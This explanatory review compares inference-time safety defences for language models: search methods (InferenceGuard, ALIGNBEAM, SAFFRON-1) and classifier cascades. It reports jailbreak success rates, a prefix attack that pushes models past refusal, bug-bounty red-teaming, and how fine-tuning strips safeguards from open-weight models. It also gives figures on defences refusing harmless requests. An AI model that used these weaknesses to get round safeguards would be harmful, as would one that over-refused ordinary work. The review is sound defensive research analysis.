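Ji and colleagues tested two base models on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset: Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which is Alpaca-7B after three rounds of Safe RLHF. An answer counts as safe if its total cost is at most 10. Each cell gives the share of safe answers, the average reward and the seconds per answer.

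| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 29.47%, 6.15, 1.1 s | 75.89%, 5.83, 1.2 s |
| Best-of-200 with λ | 54.2%, 5.25, 58 s | 85.8%, 6.61, 58 s |
| Best-of-200 with the budget rule | 60.07%, 7.51, 58 s | 97.76%, 9.01, 58 s |
| Beam search with λ | 50.19%, 6.58, 32 s | 87.35%, 8.63, 64 s |
| Beam search with the budget rule | 58.89%, 8.29, 39 s | 97.36%, 10.31, 39 s |
| ARGS, guided by cost alone | 81.6%, 0.19, 78 s | 98.4%, 0.01, 90 s |
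| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.14%, 7.08, 65 s | 99.7%, 10.26, 39 s |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.04%, 6.81, 71 s | 100%, 10.27, 39 s |

Beam search and InferenceGuard both used 128 candidates here. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) published the work in a journal as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.

The Best-of-200 rows isolate the effect of the budget rule because only the scoring differs. Replacing λ with the budget raised both safety and reward on both models. On Beaver, the λ version had the lower average cost, −3.62 against −2.98, yet over six times as many of its answers exceeded the budget. But Ji and colleagues mostly used a single λ of 5 instead of calibrating it to the budget the way LARA does, so a better λ might have narrowed the gap.

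On Alpaca, most of InferenceGuard's advantage over beam search with the same budget rule seems to come from the second round of sampling. Without the critic, InferenceGuard raised the safety rate from 58.89% to 88.14%, and the critic added about three more points. Reward fell from 8.29 to 6.81. Blocking tokens may also make the writing clumsier. In one example from Ji and colleagues, InferenceGuard with the critic refuses to help with a cyberattack because "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality".

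The ARGS row shows that the safety rate can be misleading on its own. Picking each token for its low cost produced many answers within budget, but they were very short and received almost no reward.

The same cost model trained the critic, guided the search and graded the answers, so the 91.04% is the share of prompts whose final answer this model scored as within budget. An independent judge or human raters might well find a lower rate.

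On Beaver, InferenceGuard took no longer than beam search with the budget rule. On Alpaca, it took up to 71 seconds, compared with 39 for beam search, presumably because it had to resample more often. InferenceGuard with the critic took about 65 times as long as generating a single sample on Alpaca and 33 times as long on Beaver.

### What the search needs from the weights

With Alpaca, Best-of-200 with the budget rule reached only 60% safety, and 500 samples raised this only to 66%. The rule picks an answer within budget whenever there is one, so Alpaca apparently produced none in 500 attempts for about a third of the prompts. Beaver apparently produced none in 200 attempts for only about 2% of prompts. Alpaca's 29.47% safety rate is an average over prompts. If every prompt had that chance of a safe answer, 20 samples would include at least one 99.9% of the time.

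Drawing more samples helps little with such prompts unless the sampling distribution changes. InferenceGuard's token blocking changes it crudely, by forcing the policy away from its usual wording. Safety training changes it much more thoroughly and makes the search easier.

Because Beaver is Alpaca plus safety training, the table also shows how training compares with search. Training alone kept 76% of answers within budget and took 1.2 seconds per answer. Search alone kept 91% within budget but took 71 seconds. Combining them kept 100% within budget, took 39 seconds, and earned a much higher reward than either alone. This measure may understate Beaver's safety. Safe RLHF had found very few of its final model's answers harmful on other prompts, so people would probably not object to some of the 24% that exceeded the budget here.

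The 100% was also measured on a finite set of prompts. If Ji and colleagues used all 3,400 test prompts, zero failures would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about one in 1,100. They leave jailbreaks to future work. A successful jailbreak could leave the search with as few safe candidates as it had with Alpaca.

### When fine-tuning erodes the weights

A model can also lose its safety training without an attacker. Developers often train a finished chatbot further on text from a field such as medicine or finance, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that two safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Align-256 and Align-10k, had attack success rates of 85.70% and 59.60%, respectively, after fine-tuning on 100 harmless samples.

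Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut these rates to 34.85% and 2.12%, with no change to the weights. The phrase contains no information about what is dangerous, so the models must have retained some. It worked much better on Align-10k, which, judging by the names, was trained on more safety examples.

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, let a second model influence the opening words. This anchor is a small safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and it runs alongside the fine-tuned specialist. For each of the first few tokens, ALIGNBEAM mixes the two models' probabilities:

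$$f(v)=\alpha\,p_{\text{anchor}}(v)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{specialist}}(v)$$

Suppose the specialist would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 70% of the time and with "I" (as in "I cannot help") 5% of the time, while the anchor's probabilities are 2% and 80%. With α at 0.5, "Sure" scores 0.36 and "I" scores 0.425, so "I" ranks higher.

Earlier mixing methods worked only if both models divided text into the same tokens. ALIGNBEAM converts each of the anchor's 50 most likely tokens into text and looks for the same text among the specialist's tokens. When the models come from different families, about 12% of the anchor's tokens have no single match, and the default version drops them. ALIGNBEAM also excludes tokens outside the anchor's top 50, no matter how probable they are for the specialist.

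In its standard setting, ALIGNBEAM starts three candidates from the three highest-scoring first tokens and extends each with five more mixed tokens. The specialist then finishes all three alone. Another copy of the anchor model acts as a judge and rates each candidate for harm from 1 to 5, and the system returns the safest.

### ALIGNBEAM's results

Chawla and colleagues tested models specialized in medicine, finance and mathematics, and two general models trained only to predict text. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 22 phrases, such as "I cannot". The average refusal rate across the five models rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and from 25.9% to 76.4% on the standard HarmBench requests.

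On WildJailbreak, which wraps harmful requests in longer stories, refusals rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the harmful part of an answer coming after the mixed opening. Similarly, with six mixed tokens, the mathematics model apologised and then gave the harmful answer. They extended the mixing to 20 tokens, which reduced this behaviour but didn't end it.

Counting phrases can badly misstate safety. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the anchor, only 7.1% of answers on AdvBench contained a listed phrase, but a separate judge model rated 99.6% of all answers safe.

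For the general model Llama-3.1-8B, Chawla and colleagues compared ALIGNBEAM with simpler defences. The slowdowns are ranges over several tests.

| Defence | AdvBench refusals | HarmBench refusals | Refusals of 100 harmless requests | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 15.0% | 10% | none |
| Fixed refusal opening | 97.7% | 82.0% | 29% | 2.4–3.2× |
| Llama Guard, checking answers | 99.4% | 98.2% | 39% | 3.9–5.5× |
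| ALIGNBEAM, three candidates | 94.4% | 79.6% | 26% | 4.6–6.6× |

ALIGNBEAM refused fewer harmless requests than Llama Guard, but it hardly differed from the fixed opening "I cannot comply with that request because...", which needs no second model and ran faster. The judge models rated 91.6% of answers to the standard HarmBench requests safe for each method.

Choosing among candidates contributed little to ALIGNBEAM's safety. Removing the judge raised refusals on AdvBench from 94.4% to 97.9%, but also raised them from 40.0% to 46.4% on XSTest, which includes many safe requests that sound dangerous. The anchor's training mattered more. Replacing the anchor with a version of the same model without that training cut refusals on AdvBench to 69.4%. Much of the safety that ALIGNBEAM adds at run time thus comes from another model's trained weights, as does the tendency to refuse harmless requests.

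Most of these tests don't show that ALIGNBEAM restores lost safety, because Chawla and colleagues did not measure the specialist models before their specialised training. The mathematics model had never learned to refuse. In one experiment that does make the comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on wealth-management conversations and then added ALIGNBEAM. The table gives the share of answers that judge models rated safe.

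| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With ALIGNBEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| HarmBench, standard | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| HarmBench, with context | 98.4% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 83.6% | 75.7% | 85.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 62.2% | 81.4% | 62.9% |

Fine-tuning did limited damage here, and ALIGNBEAM reversed it on the two tests where it appeared. One of these, HarmBench with context, has only 62 prompts. On WildJailbreak, the fine-tuned model did better than the original, and adding ALIGNBEAM removed the gain. ALIGNBEAM also lowered the original model's score on that test from 62.2% to 52.0%. Evidently, a small anchor can override safer outputs from a larger model that is already safety-trained. By the phrase count, the fine-tuned model with ALIGNBEAM refused 53 of 100 harmless requests.

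With a single candidate and no judge, generation takes about twice as long, and Chawla and colleagues estimate that this setup keeps around 80% of the safety gain. They measured ordinary usefulness only with a single candidate, using a more permissive prompt for the anchor. The mathematics model's score on school-level problems fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, and the medical model's score on exam questions fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The medical score was already so low that a loss would have been hard to detect, and neither result covers the stricter setting used for the main safety figures.

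Retraining may restore safety with fewer resources. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless samples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *ALIGNBEAM* objects in its conference abstract that retraining requires the model's weights, data and computing power. But ALIGNBEAM needs the specialist's token probabilities at every mixed step, and most people with that access probably have the weights too.

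## SAFFRON-1: what tree search for safety costs

The methods that Ji and colleagues compared took between one second and a minute and a half per answer, so their results don't show which kind of search gives the most safety for a fixed amount of computing. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with one chat model, Llama 3 8B, and one jailbreak. With the same amount of computing, Best-of-N protected the model better than beam search or MCTS. Qiu and colleagues attributed this to the computing needed to score every branch. They designed a tree search that needs less, SAFFRON-1, and it protected the model better than Best-of-N.

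### Three searches on one budget

The jailbreak exploits the weakness that Akhondzadeh and colleagues described, in which the model may keep complying once its answer contains a few compliant words. The scoring model was Llama Guard 3 1B, a small version of the widely used filter, with about an eighth as many parameters as the chat model. Qiu and colleagues measured compute in TFLOP (trillions of arithmetic operations).

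At about 90 TFLOP, the attack success rate was around 0.5 against Best-of-N, 0.7 against beam search and 0.8 against MCTS. This first comparison used a tenth of a set of harmful prompts, apparently only 32 of them, since the exact rates from it are all multiples of 1/32. Qiu and colleagues then made the tree searches explore more:

| Search | Exploration | TFLOP | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
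| Beam search | 2 children per node | 122 | 0.781 |
| Beam search | 4 children per node | 320 | 0.562 |
| MCTS | No lookahead | 81 | 0.906 |
| MCTS | Lookahead of 2 steps | 87 | 0.875 |

A node is a partial answer, and its children are the continuations the search tries. Doubling the number of children per node made beam search safer but used 2.6 times as much compute, and it still did no better than Best-of-N at 90 TFLOP. Lookahead in MCTS improved the result by a single prompt.

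Qiu and colleagues conclude that more exploration makes tree search less efficient, which they measure as

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\ln(L/C)}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

where *C* is the compute used and *L* is an upper limit that they chose, 500 TFLOP for beam search and 100 for MCTS. The conclusion depends on that choice. With a limit of 4,000 for both, the searches that explored more would come out slightly ahead. The direct comparison with Best-of-N doesn't have this problem.

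### What each branch costs

Best-of-N calls the scoring model once per finished answer, whereas a tree search calls it for every branch it evaluates. A beam search that keeps four partial answers, tries four next tokens for each and generates 32 tokens makes 4 × 4 × 32 = 512 calls, compared with four for Best-of-4. Each call also takes a lot of compute if the scoring model has to reprocess the whole answer so far. Caching the model's intermediate results avoids this, because the model then processes only the new token.

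The next table shows how many answer tokens the scoring model has to process, excluding prompt tokens. The chat model does about the same amount of computation in every row.

| Method | Scoring calls | Tokens processed with caching | Tokens processed without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 128 | 128 |
| Beam search, one call per branch | 512 | 512 | 8,448 |
| Beam search, one call per partial answer | 128 | 124 | 1,984 |

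SAFFRON-1 combines caching with scoring all the branches of a partial answer in one call, so scoring takes about as much compute in beam search as in Best-of-N.

Qiu and colleagues also point out that tree search on a maths problem can take a majority vote among its final answers, which is impossible for open-ended requests. But Best-of-N can't take a vote on those requests either, so the lack of a vote explains only why tree search loses an advantage it has in maths, not why it fell behind.

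Inaccurate scores are another possible cause. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which complex tree search beat simple ranking only if the reward model was at least 90% accurate. A filter judging half-written answers might well be less accurate than that. However, SAFFRON-1 learned its scores for half-written answers from the same filter and still beat Best-of-N, which suggests that the compute that tree search needs was the larger problem here.

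### Scoring every next token at once

An ordinary scoring model *R* takes a text and returns one number. Qiu and colleagues replace it with a model *M* that takes the text so far, *s*, and returns a number for every token in the vocabulary. The number for token *a* estimates *R*(*sa*), the score the text would get if *a* came next.

At each step, the search takes the chat model's most likely next tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches at least 80%. It then calls *M* once for each partial answer and keeps the *N* continuations with the highest safety scores, where *N* is the width of the search.

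The plausibility limit keeps the text grammatical, but it can exclude the safest continuation. Suppose the drain chatbot has written "Pour in drain cleaner" and gives "then" a probability of 50%, "and" 25%, "but" 15% and "never" 6%. The search considers only the first three words because they already add up to 90%, so it cannot choose "never", whatever its safety score. A wider search has the same limit, but it keeps more partial answers from which a refusal might still become plausible.

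Training *M* in the obvious way would mean scoring every plausible next token at every point in the training text, which would bring back the cost that the method is meant to avoid. Qiu and colleagues instead use only the token that actually came next. For a text with tokens *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the loss at position *j* is

$$\big(M(s_1\ldots s_{j-1})_{s_j}-R(s_1\ldots s_j)\big)^2$$

The subscript selects the prediction for the actual next token. Llama Guard scored four million token positions once, in advance, in a public collection of conversations. *M* started as a copy of Llama Guard, and training changed only a small number of its parameters.

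The scores run from −10 to 10, and most of *M*'s predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's. This is encouraging, but the search also relies on predictions for tokens that never followed the text in question, which *M* has to make by generalising from other texts.

Some tokens, including many non-English ones, never appear in the training conversations. Each token has its own trainable number in *M*'s output layer, and Qiu and colleagues prove that training never corrects this number for an absent token, so the token's score could be arbitrarily high. SAFFRON-1 sets the score of every absent token to minus infinity so that the search never picks it.

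C-MCTS did the opposite and kept actions whose predicted costs were too uncertain to rely on. Banning unseen tokens is safer, but a chatbot that serves speakers of other languages would need training conversations in those languages. The ban also doesn't cover familiar tokens in unfamiliar contexts, where the scores may be just as unreliable.

The last component is a shared cache. Partial answers in a tree search often begin with the same words, so SAFFRON-1 keeps their intermediate results in a tree that stores each shared opening once. If two 32-token answers share their first 20 tokens, the cache holds results for 44 tokens instead of 64. Qiu and colleagues gave Best-of-N the same cache when they compared how safety improves with compute, so caching alone doesn't explain SAFFRON-1's lead over Best-of-N.

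### Results

In the main comparison, every method had the average compute of Best-of-32. These are the attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts:

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.660 | 0.897 |
| MCTS | 0.435 | 0.794 |
| Beam search | 0.415 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-N | 0.285 | 0.582 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.175 | 0.409 |

The first comparison used a tenth of the full set, and the second column uses all of it. The difference between beam search and MCTS could be due to chance, but Best-of-N's lead over both is too large to be. SAFFRON-1 needed roughly 60 TFLOP to lower the attack success rate to about 0.4, while the best of the other methods needed about 190.

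Widening the search reduced the success rate on Harmful HEx-PHI further:

| Search width | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.897 |
| 1 | 0.827 |
| 2 | 0.742 |
| 4 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 0.558 |
| 16 | 0.497 |
| 32 | 0.382 |
| 64 | 0.336 |

From width 1 to width 64, each doubling of the width lowered the attack's success rate by about 8 percentage points on average. At width 64, one prompt in three still drew a harmful answer. Even if the success rate kept falling at this pace, the width would have to exceed 1,000 before the attack stopped working.

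SAFFRON-1 uses less compute than other searches, but much more than an ordinary answer. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 0.5 TFLOP to write 32 tokens, not counting the prompt, so 60 TFLOP is enough for more than 100 such answers.

### Limits of the tests

Every answer in these experiments had at most 32 tokens, about two sentences. That is long enough to see whether the model starts to comply or refuse, but too short for detailed instructions. A longer answer also gives the model more chances to produce harmful text. For example, ALIGNBEAM's mathematics model apologised and then gave the harmful answer.

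The experiments also test only one type of attack, which a search over next tokens is well suited to counter. The attack pushes the model past the point where it normally refuses, and the search can undo this by finding a way back to a refusal. If an attack disguised the request from both the chat model and Llama Guard, the search might have no reliable score to follow.

Qiu and colleagues compared the wording of SAFFRON-1's answers with that of one training-based defence, DeepAlign, which was designed for this attack. They gave no attack success rate for DeepAlign. About 77% of DeepAlign's answers contained the same stock refusal right after the attacker's opening, while SAFFRON-1's refusals were more varied and sometimes offered help, such as advice on finding support in a crisis. A repetitive refusal is still safe, so this comparison doesn't show whether search or training protects better.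 DeepAlign adds no search at run time.

Both test sets consist of harmful prompts, so the results don't show how the search affects answers to ordinary prompts. SAFFRON-1 ranks continuations by safety alone and relies on the plausibility limit to keep answers helpful. In Ji and colleagues' tests, ARGS also picked tokens for safety alone and lost almost all its reward.

The comparison also leaves out a defence that needs much less compute. A system could write one answer, call Llama Guard once and replace the answer with a fixed refusal if the filter flags it. None of the tested searches could fall back on such a refusal. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* identifies compute and the quality of reward models as the two major bottlenecks for tree search in language models generally. A single check avoids most of the compute but still needs an accurate model.

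### Checking one answer instead of searching

The AI company Anthropic uses such checks to protect its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as Claude writes it and estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The second classifier makes the same kind of prediction as InferenceGuard's critic, but the system generates only one answer and uses the prediction only to decide whether to stop it.

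The name comes from the constitution that developers write to generate the training data, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each category, and the developers translate and paraphrase them to add variety. To change the rules, they edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers, without changing Claude's weights.

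Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and the best-known results come from different ones. People spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking one version, a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the prototype answering all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for normal use.

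The later version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. This version covered only chemical weapons. When the improved method used the prototype's broader list, which also included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field.

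Sharma and colleagues also separated the effect of safety training from that of the classifiers, using a sample of prompts from the human attackers:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training made little difference on these prompts, while the classifiers stopped almost all the remaining attacks. The sample probably understates how much safety training helps in general. Participants had often reworded their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. Plainly worded requests, which safety training handles best, would have been rare.

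### Making the check cheaper

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's next system. They first replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with one that reads both together, because an answer can look harmless without its prompt. This made the system more robust, but the safeguards needed 50% more compute.

A cascade brought the compute back down. A first classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. If the first uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of the traffic, the average compute is 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 of what it would be if the second read everything. The first classifier can be allowed many false alarms, since each one only leads to a second check.

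In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations Claude already computes while writing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with the separate classifier's.

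Training the probe raises a problem familiar from critics. The labels say only whether a whole exchange is harmful, but a harmful and a harmless answer may begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for a shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token *t* by

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

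where *z̄* is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If τ is 1 and an answer had just two scores, −3 for the opening and 4 for a later passage, the later passage would get 99.9% of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without being penalised for what follows.

The combination worked better than either part alone. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe therefore seems less likely to share the separate classifier's mistakes than a second classifier would be, even though it was trained on the same kind of data.

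The next table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that, on more than five of the eight target questions, elicited at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute, relative to the first generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
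| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute the earlier classifiers used. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude itself. SAFFRON-1 used as much compute on each prompt as it takes to generate more than 100 short answers.

The fall in cost is much more certain than the gain in protection. Even if the final system had been no more robust than the first generation, there would have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Bounty participants hadn't found one for the two-stage cascade either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

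The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. The final system refuses 0.05% of queries, or about one in 2,000. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' paper, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation system refused.

Such a low rate is easier to reach for weapons than for subjects in which harmful and ordinary requests look alike. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a classifier to block misuse for hacking. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, so after a false alarm the user still gets an answer, though of lower quality. *Improving Fable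 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier to flag far fewer harmless requests.

Checks can take even less compute if they don't have to stop the answer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. The conversation is already in the model's cache, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be high for a system that refuses requests, but these flags help people find misuse afterwards.

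These results don't prove that classifiers protect better than search, because the attacks, the models and the definitions of a harmful answer all differ. An attack on Claude succeeded only if it obtained detailed information about weapons, while SAFFRON-1's tests covered many kinds of harm in two-sentence answers. A classifier can only block an answer, whereas a search may find one that is safe and useful. But when a refusal is acceptable, the evidence gives a developer little reason to use tree search before trying a classifier.

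### When users hold the weights

Search and classifiers work only if whoever runs the model also runs them. Qiu and colleagues accept that their method suits only closed models, which users reach through a company's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that external safeguards are trivial to disable for a user with access to the model. The search, the scoring model and the filter are separate programs, so the user can generate text without them. The user can also leave out a probe, even though it reads the model's own activations.

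Constraints in the weights stay with the downloaded copy, but users can remove those too. The UK AI Security Institute says they can be removed from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. The University of Waterloo reports that a team it led with FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 leading open-weight models and could modify every one to bypass its safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make removing them more work.

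Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues find that this filtering can give more durable protection when it covers a whole scientific field. It does less for simple behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, and it was ineffective in one test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.

A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can add a classifier or withdraw the model the same day. With an open-weight model, it can't recall copies people have already downloaded, and any new classifier it publishes will protect only the users who choose to run it.

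## Filtering and ranking: how more sampling can select more unsafe answers

Constrained Best-of-N samples N answers, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. Ji and colleagues tested this design when they combined Best-of-200 with their budget rule. Increasing N gives the system more safe answers to choose from, but Wachi and colleagues prove that it can also make the returned answer more likely to be unsafe, even when the filter is almost always right.

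### Contamination and amplification

This failure requires errors by two models. The filter accepts a few unsafe answers, and the reward model may then score one of them above all the safe answers, so the system returns it. Wachi and colleagues use the term "safety hacking" for any case where the system returns an answer that passed the learned filter but is actually unsafe. The term doesn't cover cases where the filter rejects every sample and the system returns nothing.

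Contamination alone does not get worse with more samples. Suppose a policy gives unsafe answers 10% of the time and we apply the example filter introduced at the start. A system that picked one accepted answer at random would return an unsafe one 0.6% of the time, whether it drew ten samples or ten thousand.

Ranking by reward is different because it selects only the top answer. In the drain example, the advice to mix two cleaners had the highest reward. If the filter wrongly accepts that answer even once, ranking will select it over any number of safe ones. Each extra sample therefore adds another chance of selecting the unsafe answer.

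### The chance of an unsafe winner

To calculate the risk, pick any reward score *t*. Let Ψ_A(*t*) be the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above *t*, and let Ψ_B(*t*) be the same chance for an unsafe sample. If at least one accepted unsafe sample scores above *t* and no accepted safe sample does, the system must return an unsafe answer. The probability of returning one is therefore at least

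$$\big(1-\Psi_A(t)\big)^N-\big(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\big)^N$$

The first term is the chance that none of the N samples is a safe, accepted answer above *t*. The second term removes the cases in which no unsafe, accepted answer is above *t* either.

In the simplest case, 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe answer. Setting *t* to the highest safe score makes Ψ_A zero and Ψ_B 0.01, so the formula becomes 1 − 0.99^N. The last column applies the same calculation to the filter described at the start. There, 10% of answers are unsafe and the filter wrongly accepts 5% of those, or 0.5% of all samples.

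| Samples | Unsafe answer returned, at 1% | Unsafe answer returned, at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

A system can return an unsafe answer 39% of the time even when only 0.6% of the answers its filter accepts are unsafe.

Usually the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlap. Suppose that one sample in 100 is unsafe, accepted and above *t*, while one in 10,000 is safe, accepted and above *t*. The formula then gives at least 63% at N = 100 and 94% at N = 500, but only 37% at N = 10,000, because by then the samples will probably include a safe answer above *t* too. Whether unsafe answers still win depends on what happens at even higher scores, so the threshold has to rise with N. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe winner tends to 1 if some sequence of thresholds *t_N* satisfies

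$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N)\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad N\,\Psi_B(t_N)\to\infty$$

Each product is the expected number of samples above the threshold. The condition holds if, at high enough rewards, the expected number of safe answers approaches zero while that of unsafe answers keeps growing. The unsafe answers then have the heavier upper tail.

The condition doesn't include average accuracy, and high average accuracy does not prevent the failure. In one construction in the paper, a model has two possible answers. It gives the unsafe one with probability ε, the filter barely accepts it, and the reward model scores it slightly above the safe one. As ε shrinks, the average errors of the filter and the reward model shrink to zero. Yet about ln(1/δ)/ε samples are enough to return the unsafe answer with probability 1 − δ. For an ε of 0.1%, 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of returning it. If the unsafe answer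 is ten times rarer, it takes 30,000. In this example, a better filter allows proportionally more sampling at the same risk, but with enough samples the unsafe answer is still almost certain to be returned.

### What the simulation isolates

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation where 39% of answers are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Accepted answers have a true reward of 0.8 if they are safe and 0.2 if they are unsafe. The reward model's scores equal these values plus random errors, which have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1 for unsafe ones.

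When the filter accepted at least one answer, the system returned an unsafe one 2.3% of the time with one sample and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 samples. The average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. With 8,192 samples, the filtered pool holds around 3,200 safe answers and 82 unsafe ones. The best safe score is typically about 1.5 and the best unsafe score about 2.6, so the larger scoring errors on unsafe answers outweigh both their rarity and their lower quality.

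Changing only the size of those errors changed the outcome completely:

| Standard deviation of errors on unsafe answers | Unsafe answer returned, at 8,192 samples |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 69.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.96% |
| 1.2 | 99.98% |

In the top row, where the reward model was equally accurate on both kinds of answer, the unsafe share reached zero by 32 samples. Ranking corrected the filter's mistakes here because the best safe answers outscored the unsafe ones. Random selection from the accepted answers kept the unsafe share near its original level at every sample size.

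### The same answers ranked by two reward models

The simulation assumes the shape of its tails, so it can't show which kind real reward models have. To find out, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 test prompts, drawn from three collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 8B accepted an answer if it estimated at least a 95% chance that the answer was safe. A separate classifier from the HarmBench project then labeled which accepted answers were actually unsafe.

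They then ranked the same accepted answers with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork. The table separates cases where an unsafe answer won because the pool contained no safe one from cases where it outscored the safe ones. The rates exclude cases where the filter rejected every answer. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | One sample | 256 samples, Beaver | 256 samples, Skywork |
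|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer returned | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe answer in the pool | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

More sampling made it much less common for the pool to contain only unsafe answers, which improved safety. It also put safe and unsafe answers together in more pools, where an unsafe answer could be selected. The resulting loss of safety was larger than the gain with Beaver and smaller than the gain with Skywork.

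The reversal occurred with the same policy, answers, filter decisions and safety labels, so a developer who knew everything about the filter still couldn't have predicted whether 256 samples would be safer than one. The developer therefore has to test the filter and the reward model together, at the number of samples the finished system will use.

The difference probably comes from what the two models learned. Beaver is Safe RLHF's reward model, which scores only helpfulness. When a request is harmful, a detailed answer can easily seem more helpful than a refusal. Skywork learned from general preferences, which probably penalised some harmful answers. If so, separating reward from cost is riskier when a filter only accepts or rejects answers. LARA also uses separate scores, but it subtracts the cost when it ranks answers, so one that looks somewhat harmful still loses points.

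Skywork's result may not hold for larger samples. Its safe answers had the heavier observed tail among 256 samples per prompt, but rarer answers with higher scores could reverse the ranking again. An average can also hide large differences between prompts. If the tail condition holds for a tenth of all prompts, the overall rate of unsafe answers can't settle below 10% as N grows, however well the system handles the other prompts.

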